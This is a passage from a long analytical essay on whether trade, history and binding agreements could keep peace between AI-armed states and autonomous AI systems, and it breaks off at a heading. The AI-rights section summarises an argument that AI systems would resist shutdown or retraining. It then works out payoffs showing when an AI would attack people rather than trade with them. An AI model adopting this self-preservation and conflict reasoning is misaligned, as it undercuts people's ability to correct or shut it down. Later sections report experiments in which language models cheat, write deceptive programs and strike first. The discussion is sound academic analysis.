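The political scientist Dale Copeland has argued since the 1990s that a country deciding whether to fight weighs war against the trade it expects in future, rather than the current level of trade. A country that depends heavily on a rival has good reason to keep the peace if it expects the trade to continue. But if it expects the rival to cut it off, dependence makes war more attractive, because waiting will leave it poorer and weaker. Japan in 1941 is a standard example. It bought most of its oil from the United States, and when the Americans stopped selling, Japanese leaders expected their armed forces to run out of fuel.

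This could explain why heavy trade preceded some wars and not others. This explanation is hard to test, because nobody can observe expectations directly and because expectations of war also affect trade. As *Rivalries war and trade* points out, firms that anticipate a war may replace suppliers in the enemy country before it starts, and governments may impose tariffs or sanctions. A fall in expected trade can therefore result from the approach of war as well as help cause it.

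### How much would lost trade help?

Trade does more to prevent some kinds of war than others. In the gamble on weakness, without any trade, A gambled whenever it thought the chance of a tough B was below 62.5 percent. Suppose that war would also end trade worth 0.15 to each side. A tough B would then concede up to 0.70 and a weak B up to 0.95, while war would be worth only 0.25 to A. If t is the chance that B is tough, the higher demand is better for A only if

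0.95 × (1 − t) + 0.25 × t > 0.70,

which means that t must be below about 36 percent. The table shows how this threshold changes with who would lose the trade, and how much A can demand without any risk of war.

| What war would end | A gambles if the chance of a tough B is below | A's safe demand |
|---|---|---|
| No trade | 62.5% | 0.55 |
| Trade worth 0.15 to each side | 36% | 0.70 |
| Trade worth 0.15 to A only | 45% | 0.55 |
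| Trade worth 0.15 to B only | 45% | 0.70 |
| Trade worth 0.15 to each, but 80% likely to end anyway | 54% | 0.58 |

If A thinks B is equally likely to be tough or weak, A gambles in the first and last cases and plays safe in the others. The last row illustrates Copeland's point that trade does little to restrain two sides that already expect to lose it.

One-sided dependence also reduces the danger of war, but when B is the dependent side, it gets a smaller share of the prize. A can safely demand 0.70, compared with 0.55 when neither depends on the other. CSIS traces this concern to the economist Albert Hirschman, who argued in 1945 that a country can use a weaker partner's dependence to coerce it. The weaker partner may therefore want to trade less, which would improve its bargaining position but also bring back some of the risk of war.

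Trade is a weaker remedy for a rapid shift in power. In the preventive-war example, a war would cost the declining side 1, and that side could tolerate a fall of 6.7 percentage points in its chance of winning before it preferred to attack. If it also gained 0.1 a year from trading with its rival, losing that trade for ever would cost it another 1 at the same discount factor of 0.9. The cost of war would double to 2, but the declining side could still tolerate a fall of only 7.8 points.

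The improvement is small because lost trade, like any other damage from war, also weakens the declining side in later bargaining. The motive to attack disappears at a cost of 4, but reaching that would take trade worth over 0.3 a year, and few pairs of rivals depend on each other that much.

### Chips and rare earths

States armed with AI already have this kind of trade, and they have begun to restrict it. In October 2022 the United States barred sales to buyers in China of its most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. China has a near monopoly in rare earths, metals needed for powerful magnets and many electronic parts. According to VoxTalks Economics' *The Safety Paradox*, the near monopoly covers mining, refining and the magnets themselves. China began tightening its export licences for rare earths in 2023, according to CSIS.

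The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman called this sort of tactic "weaponized interdependence" in a 2019 article. They argued that global networks tend to run through a few hubs, such as a payment system that most banks use or the only company able to make a certain machine. A state with legal power over a hub can monitor what passes through it or cut an opponent off. Interdependence then gives that state a weapon, even if both sides normally gain from the trade.

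According to Farrell and Newman, each of the two countries holds a chokepoint over the other. This could be stabilising, since each can hurt the other without using force, and a government shows its resolve by being willing to suffer the retaliation. But such exchanges can also escalate. Aizenman, Desbordes and Saadaoui (2026) found in *Bilateral Conflict Risk and Trade* that hostility over trade reduces trade substantially, and that retaliation adds to the losses over several months, whereas routine diplomatic quarrels have no effect. They estimate that worsening relations over the past decade have put about $334 billion of trade between countries at risk, half of it between the United States and China.

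Chips differ from most goods because they can add to the buyer's military power. In the preventive-war example, trade worth 0.1 a year to the declining side raised the decline it could tolerate by 1.1 percentage points. If that side earned the 0.1 by selling chips that added 2 points to its decline, the trade would make war more likely, and the seller would have reason to stop. Trade of the same value in furniture or soya beans would help a little to keep the peace.

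Governments may think even a small military effect outweighs the commercial gain from trade. *Trade Policy in the Shadow of Conflict* models trade in goods with both civilian and military uses, including semiconductors, and considers a possible war between the United States and China. It infers from actual policy that the American government values winning such a war at about 2.5 times annual GDP. If that is the difference in value between certain victory and certain defeat, raising the chance of winning by one percentage point is worth 2.5 percent of GDP, or roughly $750 billion. Aizenman and colleagues consider about $167 billion of US–China trade to be at risk, and the gain from that trade is less than the value of the goods. A government with these priorities would therefore give up all of that trade to raise its chance of winning by a quarter of a percentage point.

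Copeland's theory implies that the chip controls are dangerous while China still depends on foreign chips and expects to lose access to them. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's leading chips, is the clearest case. An invasion would probably wreck the factories or leave them without foreign parts. China would lose a lot if it could otherwise keep buying their best chips, but much less if the United States had already persuaded Taiwan not to sell them. The United States and its allies would lose their supply in either case.

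China has responded to the controls by building up its own chip industry and using its own chokepoint, rare earths, rather than by going to war. In October 2025 it announced far wider restrictions on them, then suspended these for a year as part of a truce with the United States. American policy has also changed direction more than once. In 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, then allowed them again a few months later. Chinese buyers could hardly have been sure whether future sales would be allowed.

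By late November 2026, the autumn's talks between the two governments had not resolved the dispute. The peace is consistent with Copeland's theory, under which these conditions make war more likely but not certain. It is just as consistent with the view that nuclear weapons would have prevented a war whatever happened to trade. The evidence supports Farrell and Newman's account better, since both governments have openly used their chokepoints.

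Each use of a chokepoint also gives the other side a reason to find a way round it. VoxTalks Economics reports the economist Isabelle Méjean's argument that future trade agreements could act as insurance against a loss of rare-earth supplies, because several countries outside China have deposits. If the United States found other sources of magnets and China made its own advanced chips, neither could threaten the other in this way, but both would lose less by fighting. CSIS accepts that there is a case for backup supplies in a few critical industries, but warns that reducing trade overall would on average make conflict more likely.

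### Would economic rights for AI systems make peace pay?

Autonomous AI systems do not yet have any trade that conflict could interrupt, because the law treats them as property. *AI Rights for Human Safety* argues that treating them this way is itself a cause of conflict. Salib and Goldstein consider an AI system that is about as capable as a person and has goals that only partly match its owner's. The company that owns it would prefer a closer match, say 80 percent rather than 40, so the company has reason to switch the system off or retrain it. The AI can foresee this and has reason to resist, which gives people more reason to act quickly. Both sides are in a prisoner's dilemma in which each does best by disabling the other first.

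Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, since it already expects to be shut down. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be shut down would be enough, because people couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AI systems became more capable, and because such a right only moves value from one side to the other.

Salib and Goldstein prefer the right to make contracts because a contract can leave both sides better off. They have in mind billions of ordinary deals, such as computing power in exchange for a cure for a cancer. A contract not to attack wouldn't work, because nobody would be left to sue if one side broke it. Property rights would let AI systems keep what they earned, and the right to sue would protect it from theft or damage. AI systems would then have something to lose, and the law could punish them for fraud or violence as it punishes companies. They think that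 political rights for AI systems, such as voting, are probably unnecessary.

Suppose an AI system has a 50 percent chance of winning a fight for resources worth 30 to it, and would lose 5 by fighting whether or not it won. An attack is then worth 0.5 × 30 − 5 = 10. If trade with people is worth 1.2 a year, and the AI values each year 0.9 times as much as the year before, peaceful trade is worth 12 in total, so the AI does better by trading than by attacking.

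Even a small chance each year that people will shut the system down can make attacking the better option, because the trade is then worth less to the system. With these figures, a 3 percent chance each year is enough, and at 20 percent the trade is worth only 4.3. Copeland's warning about expectations therefore applies to AI systems as well as to states. For legal rights to help, an AI system would have to believe that the trade would last, and it might doubt this because a legislature can repeal those rights.

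Trade can also change the balance of power. Salib and Goldstein suggest paying AI systems in computing power, the good that would most directly make them stronger. They think the worry that AI systems would use their earnings to gain power is less serious than it looks, because the same earnings give the systems a larger stake in peace. In the example, this holds only while the gains from trade keep up with the gains from winning. If the AI's chance of winning rose to 90 percent, an attack would be worth 22, and trade would have to be worth more than 2.2 a year for peace to be the better choice.

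### What if the AI can make everything itself?

A more basic objection is that a sufficiently capable AI system may have nothing to buy from people. If the gains from trade in the example fell from 1.2 to 0.3 a year, they would total only 3, compared with 10 from an attack. The system would still want the land, energy and raw materials that people own.

Salib and Goldstein reply that people may stay better than AI systems at some valuable tasks for a while, and that trade can continue even after that because of comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, as long as they differ in what they give up to do each task. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can produce 100 units of research or do 10 repairs, while a person can produce 1 unit of research or do 1 repair. The AI system gives up 10 units of research for each repair it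 does, while the person gives up only 1. If the system gives the person 5 units of research in exchange for a repair, both are better off.

This works only if the system's time is scarce. Suppose it could run another copy of itself for an hour by giving up only 5 units of research. The copy would carry out 10 repairs, so the system would offer people at most half a unit for each one. Nobody would accept that when they could produce a whole unit by doing research instead, and trade in repairs would end. But if every available chip were already in use for research, running the extra copy would mean giving up 100 units, or 10 per repair, as before. How long people have something to sell therefore depends partly on whether AI systems can obtain chips and energy faster than they find valuable uses for them.

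Even then, comparative advantage shows only that trade is better than no trade, not that it is better than conquest. Suppose the person's repairs are worth 5 units an hour to the AI system after it has paid for them, but the land and energy that keep the person alive could instead run machines worth 20. A system that cared only about output, and could take the land without much of a fight, would take it. The losses from fighting may still deter it, but the trade adds little deterrence. Wages could also fall below what people need to live on, and respecting every contract and property right would not oblige the system to pay more.

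Salib and Goldstein argue that deals which benefit both people and AI systems could remain possible for much longer than many people expect, though they don't claim that trade would protect people forever. If they are right, economic rights could keep the peace during the early period, when AI systems still need people to build and maintain their hardware.

### Trade between AI powers

Two autonomous AI systems that could copy each other's skills would have less reason to trade services than a person and a machine do. They might still need each other's resources if one controlled chip factories and the other had plentiful electricity. But physical resources are relatively easy to seize, so the trade might give each a reason to take what the other held.

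AI could weaken the commercial peace between states in the same way. Much of a rich country's wealth now comes from its people's work, which an occupying army can't easily force them to do well. If machines did most of the work, the wealth would lie increasingly in mines, power stations and data centres. A conqueror could run these with its own AI systems, without the population's cooperation. Angell's argument that conquest doesn't pay would then be much weaker.

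A defender could restore some of it. Data centres are fragile, and their owner can encrypt or erase the models inside so that an invader can't use them. In the example where half of the prize was lost on conquest, the bargaining range widened from 0.25 to 0.75. It would widen by the same amount whether that half was lost because people refused to work or because the owner destroyed its chips. The defender would have to convince the attacker beforehand that it could destroy the chips in time and would do so.

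## Does the decline of great-power war tell us what to expect?

The hope that AI powers could coexist also rests on history, above all on the absence of open war between great powers since 1953. If lasting features of the modern world explain this long peace, they might go on working once the great powers have advanced AI. If it is mostly luck, it is a much poorer guide. (Worked figures in this section without a named source are illustrative.)

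### What has declined and what hasn't

The decline is in wars between great powers, not in armed conflict as a whole. The political scientist Jack Levy compiled a widely used record of these wars. *Great Power Wars, 1495-1815* (Levy, 1994), an archive of the earlier data, defines such a war as one with at least one great power on each side and an average of at least 1,000 battle deaths a year. It defines a great power as a state that plays a major part in international security, is militarily strong compared with other states, and can use its forces abroad. Joshua Goldstein's *Data Analysis 3* reprints Levy's list of great powers, which begins in 1495 with states such as France, England and Spain, and ends in 1975 with the United States, the Soviet Union, China, Britain, France and West Germany.

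*War in the Modern Great Power System* (Levy, 2014) found that wars between great powers had become less frequent but more serious since the late fifteenth century. Long gaps between them were already common in the nineteenth century. After Napoleon's defeat in 1815, no two great powers went to war until Britain and France joined the Crimean War against Russia in 1854. More wars followed in 1859, 1866 and 1870, and then there was a 43-year gap before the First World War.

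The Korean War counts because China has been on the list since 1949 and Chinese and American soldiers fought each other in the war. No war since Korea counts under the same definitions. India isn't on the list, which excludes its 1962 war with China, and the border clashes between China and the Soviet Union in 1969 killed too few people to count.

Armed conflict as a whole has recently become more common. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counts conflicts that involve at least one government and cause at least 25 battle deaths in a year. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) reports 65 such conflicts in 2025, the most since its records began in 1946. A record eight were between states, up from two in 2023. Thirteen of the 65 caused at least 1,000 battle deaths, the program's threshold for a war.

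*Conflict Trends* (Rustad 2026), a report for the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), puts battle deaths in the 65 conflicts at about 153,000. Russia's war against Ukraine accounted for at least 94,700 of them. Organised violence of all kinds, including massacres of civilians and fighting between armed groups such as drug cartels, killed about 244,600 people. But none of the conflicts between states that Uppsala University names (Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, India and Pakistan, Israel and Syria) was between two great powers.

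### Pinker's case for a real decline

The psychologist Steven Pinker made the best-known case that war has declined in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). A reviewer for PRIO describes the decline in Pinker's account as jagged, reversible and mostly post-1945. In this account, human nature stays largely the same, including its violent side, but circumstances change as stronger states keep order and growing commerce gives people more to gain from one another.

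Pinker compares war deaths with the size of the world's population. A war that kills 10 million people kills one person in 200 if the world has 2 billion people, but one in 800 if it has 8 billion. The average person is in less danger in the second case, but the states are no more peaceful. Population growth therefore lowers the death rate even if governments go to war as often as ever.

The absolute number of conflict deaths also gives Pinker some support. According to Our World in Data's *War and Peace*, fewer people died in conflicts in recent decades than in most of the twentieth century. This could reflect a lower risk of war or a run of good luck.

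### How long a peace could luck produce?

Suppose that great-power wars begin at random, once in 40 years on average, and that the risk never changes. The chance of going 80 years without one is

e^(−80/40) = e^(−2) ≈ 0.135,

or about 13.5 percent. That is unlikely, but researchers usually want a probability below 5 percent before they rule out chance. The table shows how much depends on the assumed average.

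| Average time between wars | Chance of 80 years without one | Years of peace needed to bring the chance down to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 1.8% | 60 |
| 30 years | 6.9% | 90 |
| 40 years | 13.5% | 120 |
| 50 years | 20% | 150 |
| 100 years | 45% | 300 |

The political scientist Bear Braumoeller used the fourth of these averages. The Mershon Center's *An End to War?*, an Ohio State University summary of his research, reports that he found an average of two systemic wars a century over the past five hundred years, or a 2 percent chance of one each year. Systemic wars are the largest ones, which draw in much of the international system. He concluded that the world would need 150 years without a systemic war to establish a trend towards peace.

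A broader definition makes the peace look more surprising. From 1815 to 1945 there were six major wars between great powers, or about one every 22 years: the Crimean War, the wars of 1859, 1866 and 1870, and the two world wars. At that rate, the chance of no such war in the 73 years from 1953 to 2026 is about 3 percent. But starting in 1953, just after a war ended, makes the peace look more unusual. If the count starts in 1945 and includes Korea, the chance of at most one war beginning in 81 years is about 11 percent.

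Eighty years without a great-power war is some evidence that the risk has fallen, even though we can't rule out luck. Suppose the risk either is still one war in 40 years or fell after 1945 to one in 200. Eighty years of peace would have a 13.5 percent chance in the first case and a 67 percent chance in the second. Someone who started out thinking the two equally likely should now be about 83 percent confident that the risk fell, but should still put the chance of a great-power war within the next 50 years at about 30 percent. Someone who started out only 20 percent confident that the risk fell should now be about 55 percent confident, and should put the chance of war at about 44 percent.

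### Clauset's test

In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018), the computer scientist Aaron Clauset tested whether the relative peace since the Second World War could have arisen without any change in the risk of war. He used the Correlates of War data, a standard record that lists 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. The smallest caused 1,000 battle deaths, and the largest, the Second World War, caused more than 16 million.

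Clauset called a war large if it was among the deadliest quarter of wars, which meant at least 26,625 battle deaths. Ten large wars began between 1914 and 1939, or one every 2.7 years. Only five began between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years.

*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) describes many simulated histories in which each war keeps the year it began but gets a size drawn at random from the sizes of all 95 wars. The risk of a large war is therefore the same before and after 1945. About 62 percent of these histories contained a stretch of at least 64 years with no more than five large wars, and about 11 percent contained a period as violent as 1914 to 1939.

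Clauset then extended the simulations into the future. If large wars continued at the slower pace of one every 12.8 years, the pattern would have to last another 100 to 140 years to become a statistically significant trend. Even with no large wars after 2003, that date would come only a few decades sooner. But there has been at least one since then, the war in Ukraine, which caused more than three times his threshold of battle deaths in 2025 alone.

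The 62 percent figure counts a quiet stretch anywhere in the simulated history, which makes the long peace look more ordinary than a stricter test would. In a 64-year period chosen in advance, about 33 wars would normally begin, each with a one-in-four chance of being large. By a rough calculation, the chance of five or fewer large wars in that period is about 13 percent.

Clauset's test also covers all states, not only great powers. If great powers stopped fighting one another while wars became more common in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia, the worldwide count could stay roughly constant. Clauset suggests this as a possible explanation of his results. He also says that having data on only 95 wars limits what any test can detect, so he can rule out only a dramatic change in the risk. In the Nautilus interview *Here's why our postwar long peace is fragile*, he said that a model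 which included who was fighting, where and why might shorten the 100 to 140 years somewhat.

### Why a few wars dominate the record

The sizes of wars have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme cases are far more common than they are for something like human height. Clauset imagines American heights following a similar pattern with the same average, about 1.7 metres. One person would be as tall as the Empire State Building, and 180 million would be 17 centimetres tall. Someone who measured people in random order could see a long run of tiny ones and wrongly conclude that giants had died out.

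Clauset's estimate implies that, above about 7,000 battle deaths, about three in ten wars that reach a given size go on to reach ten times that size. For example, about three in ten wars that cause at least 100,000 battle deaths would reach a million, and about three in ten of those would reach ten million. He calculates that there is about a 43 percent chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War within a century, if the pattern since 1823 still holds.

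Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, studied a much longer period, using 565 events from the years 1 to 2015 that each killed more than 3,000 people. These include civil wars and mass killings by dictatorships as well as wars between states. They found no trend in how often large conflicts had occurred since 1500. Conflicts that killed at least 5 million people came 93 years apart on average, but the gaps varied so much that sixty years without one proved very little. At that average rate, a sixty-year gap would occur by chance about 52 percent of the time.

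When Cirillo and Taleb instead scaled past deaths up to today's population, as Pinker does, conflicts of that size came 35 years apart on average, and sixty quiet years would occur about 18 percent of the time. The scaling matters less to their other main result, that the average toll in the historical record understates the true average because a short record is likely to miss the rarest and worst conflicts. They estimated that the true average for large conflicts was roughly two to three times the recorded one, depending on the minimum size they set.

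This weakens one common argument for Pinker's view, that recent decades have had few war deaths. It is a weaker objection to the claim that great powers have become less willing to fight each other, since that claim is about how wars begin rather than how large they grow. Cirillo and Taleb say the data are "not in favor (nor against) a structural change in violence".

### Braumoeller's challenge and the reply

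Braumoeller's *Only the Dead* (2019) looked for declines in how often states start conflicts and in how deadly those conflicts become. Leaving out the world wars, the typical rate at which states started conflicts quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War, then abruptly fell by more than half, according to a passage from the book quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019). *Trends in International Warfare*, a page from his research group, reports that extremely lethal wars are no less likely today than in the 1930s.

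The early part of this comparison is doubtful. Before 1920, the Correlates of War data count a country as a state only if it had more than half a million people and diplomatic missions of high enough rank with Britain and France. That leaves 23 states in 1816, nearly all of them European. The record also begins just after the Napoleonic Wars, when Europe was unusually calm. Some of the apparent rise in conflict could therefore come from comparing Europe in a calm period with the whole world later.

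The reviewer for PRIO thinks Braumoeller aims much of his criticism at a claim Pinker never made, that war has declined steadily for centuries because people have become more peaceful. Pinker's account allows for periods of rising conflict and is compatible with Braumoeller's view that peaceful periods depend on international orders, such as the one the European powers built after 1815. The reviewer accepts, though, that the rate at which states start conflicts has not fallen steadily since 1816.

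Other researchers have found evidence of a break after the Second World War. They look for the year in which the sizes of wars before and after differ most, and check whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) lists several such studies. One identified 1950 and 1965 as possible turning points for wars between states. Others used a broader set of wars and also found a candidate around 1950, but one also proposed the 1830s, 1910 and 1994. The range of dates makes it harder to tie a decline to any one cause, though a break around 1950 would fit the arrival of nuclear weapons.

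The risk of great-power war has probably fallen since 1945, but the statistics alone can't establish that it has, or by how much. Much of the case depends on whether the proposed causes of peace are convincing and whether they would survive advanced AI.

### Would the causes of peace carry over?

Nuclear weapons fit the timing of the decline best, and they give leaders an obvious reason to avoid a great-power war. But they don't prevent all fighting. India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, fought a small war in 1999 and fought again in 2025. Nuclear weapons also make it harder to say what counts as an improvement. If they reduced the frequency of great-power wars from one every 40 years to one every 200, but made the average war ten times as deadly, the expected number of deaths per year would double.

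As discussed earlier, Fearon expects nuclear deterrence between major powers to survive AGI, but it protects firms and autonomous AI systems much less. Two AI systems might eventually learn to deter each other in a similar way. But it took years before each of the nuclear powers could retaliate after an attack, and they came close to war more than once during that time.

Trade explains less of the long peace than its defenders sometimes suggest. The United States and the Soviet Union traded very little with each other, so the fear of losing trade can't have restrained them. The evidence that trade prevents smaller clashes is fairly good, but *Can trade and security alliance help reduce interstate war?*, which repeated an earlier study of less serious disputes, found no clear effect on wars between states. Trade may have done more to restrain the United States and China since the 1980s. The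 previous section gave reasons to think advanced AI would weaken this restraint, both between states and between autonomous AI systems.

Democracies very rarely fight each other, which helps explain why France and Germany stopped going to war. But the Soviet Union was not a democracy, and China isn't one now, so this can't explain why either avoided war with the United States after 1953. A common explanation for peace between democracies is that voters suffer in a war and can remove the leaders who start it. Automated armies would weaken this restraint, because fewer voters would suffer. A firm answers to its owners, who may live far from the people its actions harm. An autonomous AI system has no voters, and nobody can overrule it unless its developers or a government give them that power.

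Norms against conquest are harder to assess. The United Nations Charter of 1945 forbids states to use force to take one another's territory, and governments have often refused to recognise conquests since then. The norm didn't stop Russia from invading Ukraine, although the sanctions and military aid that followed made the invasion far more damaging to Russia. The norm also depends on other states being willing to punish a conqueror, and they might not be if the conqueror had a large lead in AI.

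The existing norm is mostly about land. States have no equally clear rule against destroying a data centre or stealing a model's weights, and they would need one if data centres and weights were the main things worth fighting over. Norms restrain firms, and so does the law wherever a government can enforce it. Developers could train AI systems to respect other actors' property, but nobody can yet say how reliable that training would be, because there is no long record of how such systems behave when they could gain a great deal by breaking the rule.

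American predominance might explain why Britain, France, West Germany and Japan didn't fight one another, since all relied on American protection. It can't fully explain the peace between the United States and the Soviet Union, because neither dominated the other. Conflict fell after the Cold War, when the United States had no equal, which fits this explanation, but many other things changed at the same time.

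Braumoeller gives more weight to international order in general, meaning a group of states that accept common rules, usually under a great power's leadership. A Law & Liberty review of *Only the Dead* reports that such orders also make conflict with states outside them more likely. Governments that shared AI models, chips and safety rules could form such an order. They might live peacefully together, and their firms could settle disputes in each other's courts, while relations with a rival group grew worse.

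Predominance is also the cause least likely to help a multipolar world, which by definition has no predominant power. Among autonomous AI systems, the equivalent would be one system so much stronger than the rest that none dared to fight. If predominance kept the peace after 1991, the history of those years supports the case for a singleton more than the case against one.

### Which past resembles a world of AI powers?

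Estimating a risk from history requires deciding which past cases are similar enough to count, which philosophers and statisticians call the reference-class problem. The great powers since 1945 may be an imperfect reference class for those of the 2030s, even though several are the same countries, because the record covers states that humans led and whose relative strength mostly changed over decades. The United States also stayed ahead of its main rival throughout the Cold War, and many political scientists think the danger of war is greatest when a rising power catches up with the leader.

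Suppose the risk of war depends on how many major shifts of power occur, rather than on how many years pass. A simple rule, due to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, says that after n trials without a disaster, the chance of a disaster in the next one is 1/(n + 2). Counting years, 80 peaceful ones imply a chance of about 11 percent that war breaks out in the next ten. Now suppose that those 80 years contained only four major shifts of power, one every two decades, and that AI brings five more in a single decade. The chance that at least one of the five leads to war is

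1 − (5/6 × 6/7 × 7/8 × 8/9 × 9/10) = 0.5.

The same peaceful record gives 11 percent on one reading and 50 percent on the other. Neither number is a forecast, because the rule assumes we know almost nothing to begin with. But nobody knows which reading is closer to the truth, and the theory of preventive war gives some reason to worry that it is the second.

The number of actors could matter as well, because a low risk of war for each pair doesn't guarantee a low risk overall. Five great powers make 10 pairs, whereas fifty AI powers make 1,225. If each pair had a 0.1 percent chance of going to war in a given year, independently of the others, the five would average about one war a century. The fifty would have a 71 percent chance of at least one in any given year. Pairs aren't independent, as Clauset points out, because alliances and distance affect which states fight. Most of the fifty might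 also have nothing to fight about.

The peaceful record of firms comes mostly from places with courts and police, so it is a poor guide to how AI companies would behave if they became stronger than the state. For autonomous AI systems, the only past cases we can compare them to involve people or organisations run by people. Leaders who decided against war in a crisis were often afraid of dying, or of losing their families and cities. An AI system might not share those fears, and we can't tell from the historical record how strong its other reasons for caution would be.

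## What happens when people and AI models play these games?

Experiments can fill some of the gaps in the historical record. A researcher can set up the same dispute many times, change one condition, and see whether more of the disputes end in a fight. Some experimenters use human players, and others now use language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. (Worked figures in this section without a named source are illustrative.)

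### People in a laboratory

In *Rationalist Experiments on War*, Quek (2015) tested Fearon's two main explanations of war on people who played for money. Pairs of players acted as national leaders, A and B, bargaining over a prize worth 10 points. A war would cost each side 2 points. In the first stage the two countries were equally strong, so a war would split the prize 5 to 5 before costs. In the second stage A was stronger, and a war would split it 7 to 3. A proposed a division in the first stage, and B could accept it or fight. If B accepted, A confirmed its demand in the second stage, and B could again accept or fight.

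Quek varied whether the computer enforced A's original demand or let A raise it after becoming stronger. The experiment also varied whether players knew exactly what a war would cost their opponent or only that the cost was between 0 and 4.

When both players know the costs, both can see that fighting in the first stage is worth 5 − 2 = 3 points to B. If the computer holds A to its word, A can demand up to 7 of the 10 points and B should accept. Without enforcement, B can foresee that A will demand 9 in the second stage, because fighting then would be worth only 3 − 2 = 1 to B. The predicted outcome is therefore that B fights at once and each side ends up with 3 points.

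The commitment problem sharply increased conflict, as the theory predicts. Hiding the costs of war made no significant difference when power was about to shift.

The second result doesn't show that secrecy is harmless. Without enforcement, the theory predicts war whether or not the costs are secret, so secrecy can't make war more likely. With enforcement, A's best demands against an unknown opponent are 6 and 7, which seem to carry a 20 or 40 percent risk of war. But in the instructions reproduced in the supplement to *Rationalist Experiments on War*, everyone's actual cost is 2, and a B with that cost should reject only demands above 7. Secrecy could therefore cause a war only if somebody departed from the theory.

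The finding about commitment is more convincing, although Quek's game makes the problem about as severe as it could be, because A can't pay B anything until the second stage. In Powell's model, the rising side can at least hand over this year's prize to make up for the other side's later losses.

The stakes were also small, since nobody could earn more than $45. Quek suggests that the effect may be larger in real crises, because people may trust each other less when lives are at stake. His case study of Japan's decisions on the eve of the Pacific War was consistent with the experiment's results.

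### Do models cooperate when promises bind?

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest equivalent with language models in *CoopEval*. They had six models play four social dilemmas, games in which self-interest leads the players to a result that is worse for all of them than cooperating. One was a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the earlier arms example.

When the models played each game once, with no way to bind themselves, they all cheated throughout. This is what the theory recommends to a self-interested player. The researchers then added one of four mechanisms:

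- The same players met repeatedly without knowing which round would be the last.
- Players met new partners each round and could see their partners' past behaviour.
- Players could let a mediator choose for them, knowing in advance what it would do in every case.
- Players could sign a contract that required payments for particular actions.

Contracts and mediators were the most effective. Repeated play worked much less well when partners changed from round to round.

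Suppose a contract requires a player who cheats alone to pay the victim 1.5. Cheating a partner who keeps the agreement then earns 1.5 instead of 3, which is less than the 2 from keeping it. Keeping the agreement with a cheater earns 1.5 instead of 0, which is more than the 1 from cheating back. Each player therefore does better by keeping the agreement, whatever the other does. A mediator can reproduce Tennenholtz's matching programs by keeping the agreement when both players delegate their moves to it and cheating when only one does.

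Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which the more profitable choices spread. With the mechanisms in place, this competition made cooperation more common. The models mostly gave self-interested reasons for their decisions, so the mechanisms didn't depend on the models being kind.

This is the best experimental support for the view that AI powers would use binding agreements if they had them. But the experiment enforced the contracts and guaranteed that the mediator would keep its promises. Two rival states, or two AI systems outside any government's control, would first have to create an enforcer or mediator that both could trust.

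Models that read each other's programs could in theory cooperate without an outside enforcer. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* tested whether models could predict what a program would do and identify its type of strategy, then let them write and revise programs over repeated games. The models wrote cooperative programs, but also deceptive ones and ones that maximised their own payoff, so reading a program helps only if the reader can tell which kind it is.

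### Promises that don't bind

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, tested a weaker kind of reassurance. In each period, agents run by GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet or Google's Gemini chose whether to attack or do nothing. The payoff was highest for attacking a rival who did nothing, lower for peace, lower still for mutual attack, and lowest for being attacked while doing nothing. Any attack ended the game. Chupilkin ran four versions of the game, 80 times each.

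| Version | Games that ended in war | Average number of peaceful periods before a war |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown length | 65% | 0.02 |
| Three agents, unknown length | 81.3% | 0.5 |
| Two agents, known to last ten periods | 100% | 1.7 |
| Two agents, unknown length, public messages | 42.5% | 0.03 |

Chupilkin concludes that conflict is more likely with more than two powers and less likely when they can communicate. Both conclusions need some caution. A third agent could raise the rate of war simply by adding another potential attacker. If each agent had attacked independently with a probability of 41 percent, 65 percent of two-agent games would have ended in war, compared with 79 percent of three-agent games. The models' choices weren't really independent, but this effect could still account for much of the increase.

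The effect of the messages is harder to explain. Agents could read their rival's messages only from the second period onwards, but nearly all the wars began in the first, both with and without messages, so what the agents said can't explain most of the difference. Knowing that they would be able to talk seems to have made them less likely to attack, or perhaps the change in the prompt did. With messages, the remaining wars were also more often attacks on a rival who did nothing.

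The game tests how models respond to the temptation to strike first, rather than how well they find a deal, because it has no prize to divide and no offers to accept or reject. Chupilkin suggests that similar experiments could later explore shifting power and unequal information, among other topics.

### Models dividing goods

Other researchers have had models bargain over goods and prices, where a deal is possible and failing to reach one only means no sale. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a competition in which people wrote and refined instructions for AI agents, which then held about 120,000 negotiations with one another. How such an agent bargains partly reflects the person who instructed it, and the same would be true of a model negotiating a treaty on a government's instructions.

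Models often seem too willing to agree. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) summarises research in which models in supply-chain negotiations were more inclined than people to reach a deal, which reduced waste but made the results less equal. It also describes an earlier experiment in which agents raised their payoffs by 20 percent through tactics such as pretending to be desperate. In bargaining theory, a side that seems desperate for a deal should get a worse one. Perhaps the models responded with sympathy because developers train them to be helpful, and a rival power could exploit that.

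This readiness to agree may also depend on how the other agents behave. GPT-4 reached significantly fewer deals when some of them were greedy or hostile.

A bargainer also needs to know when to refuse a deal. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) cites an experiment by Chen and Huang in which models acting as suppliers bargained with human retailers. The models reproduced many human patterns, but they behaved stably only after the researchers specified the lowest profit they should accept. In a dispute that could lead to war, the equivalent limit is p − cA, the value of fighting. Nobody could simply give a model that number, because it depends on the odds of victory and the damage from a war that hasn't happened.

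### Simulated crises

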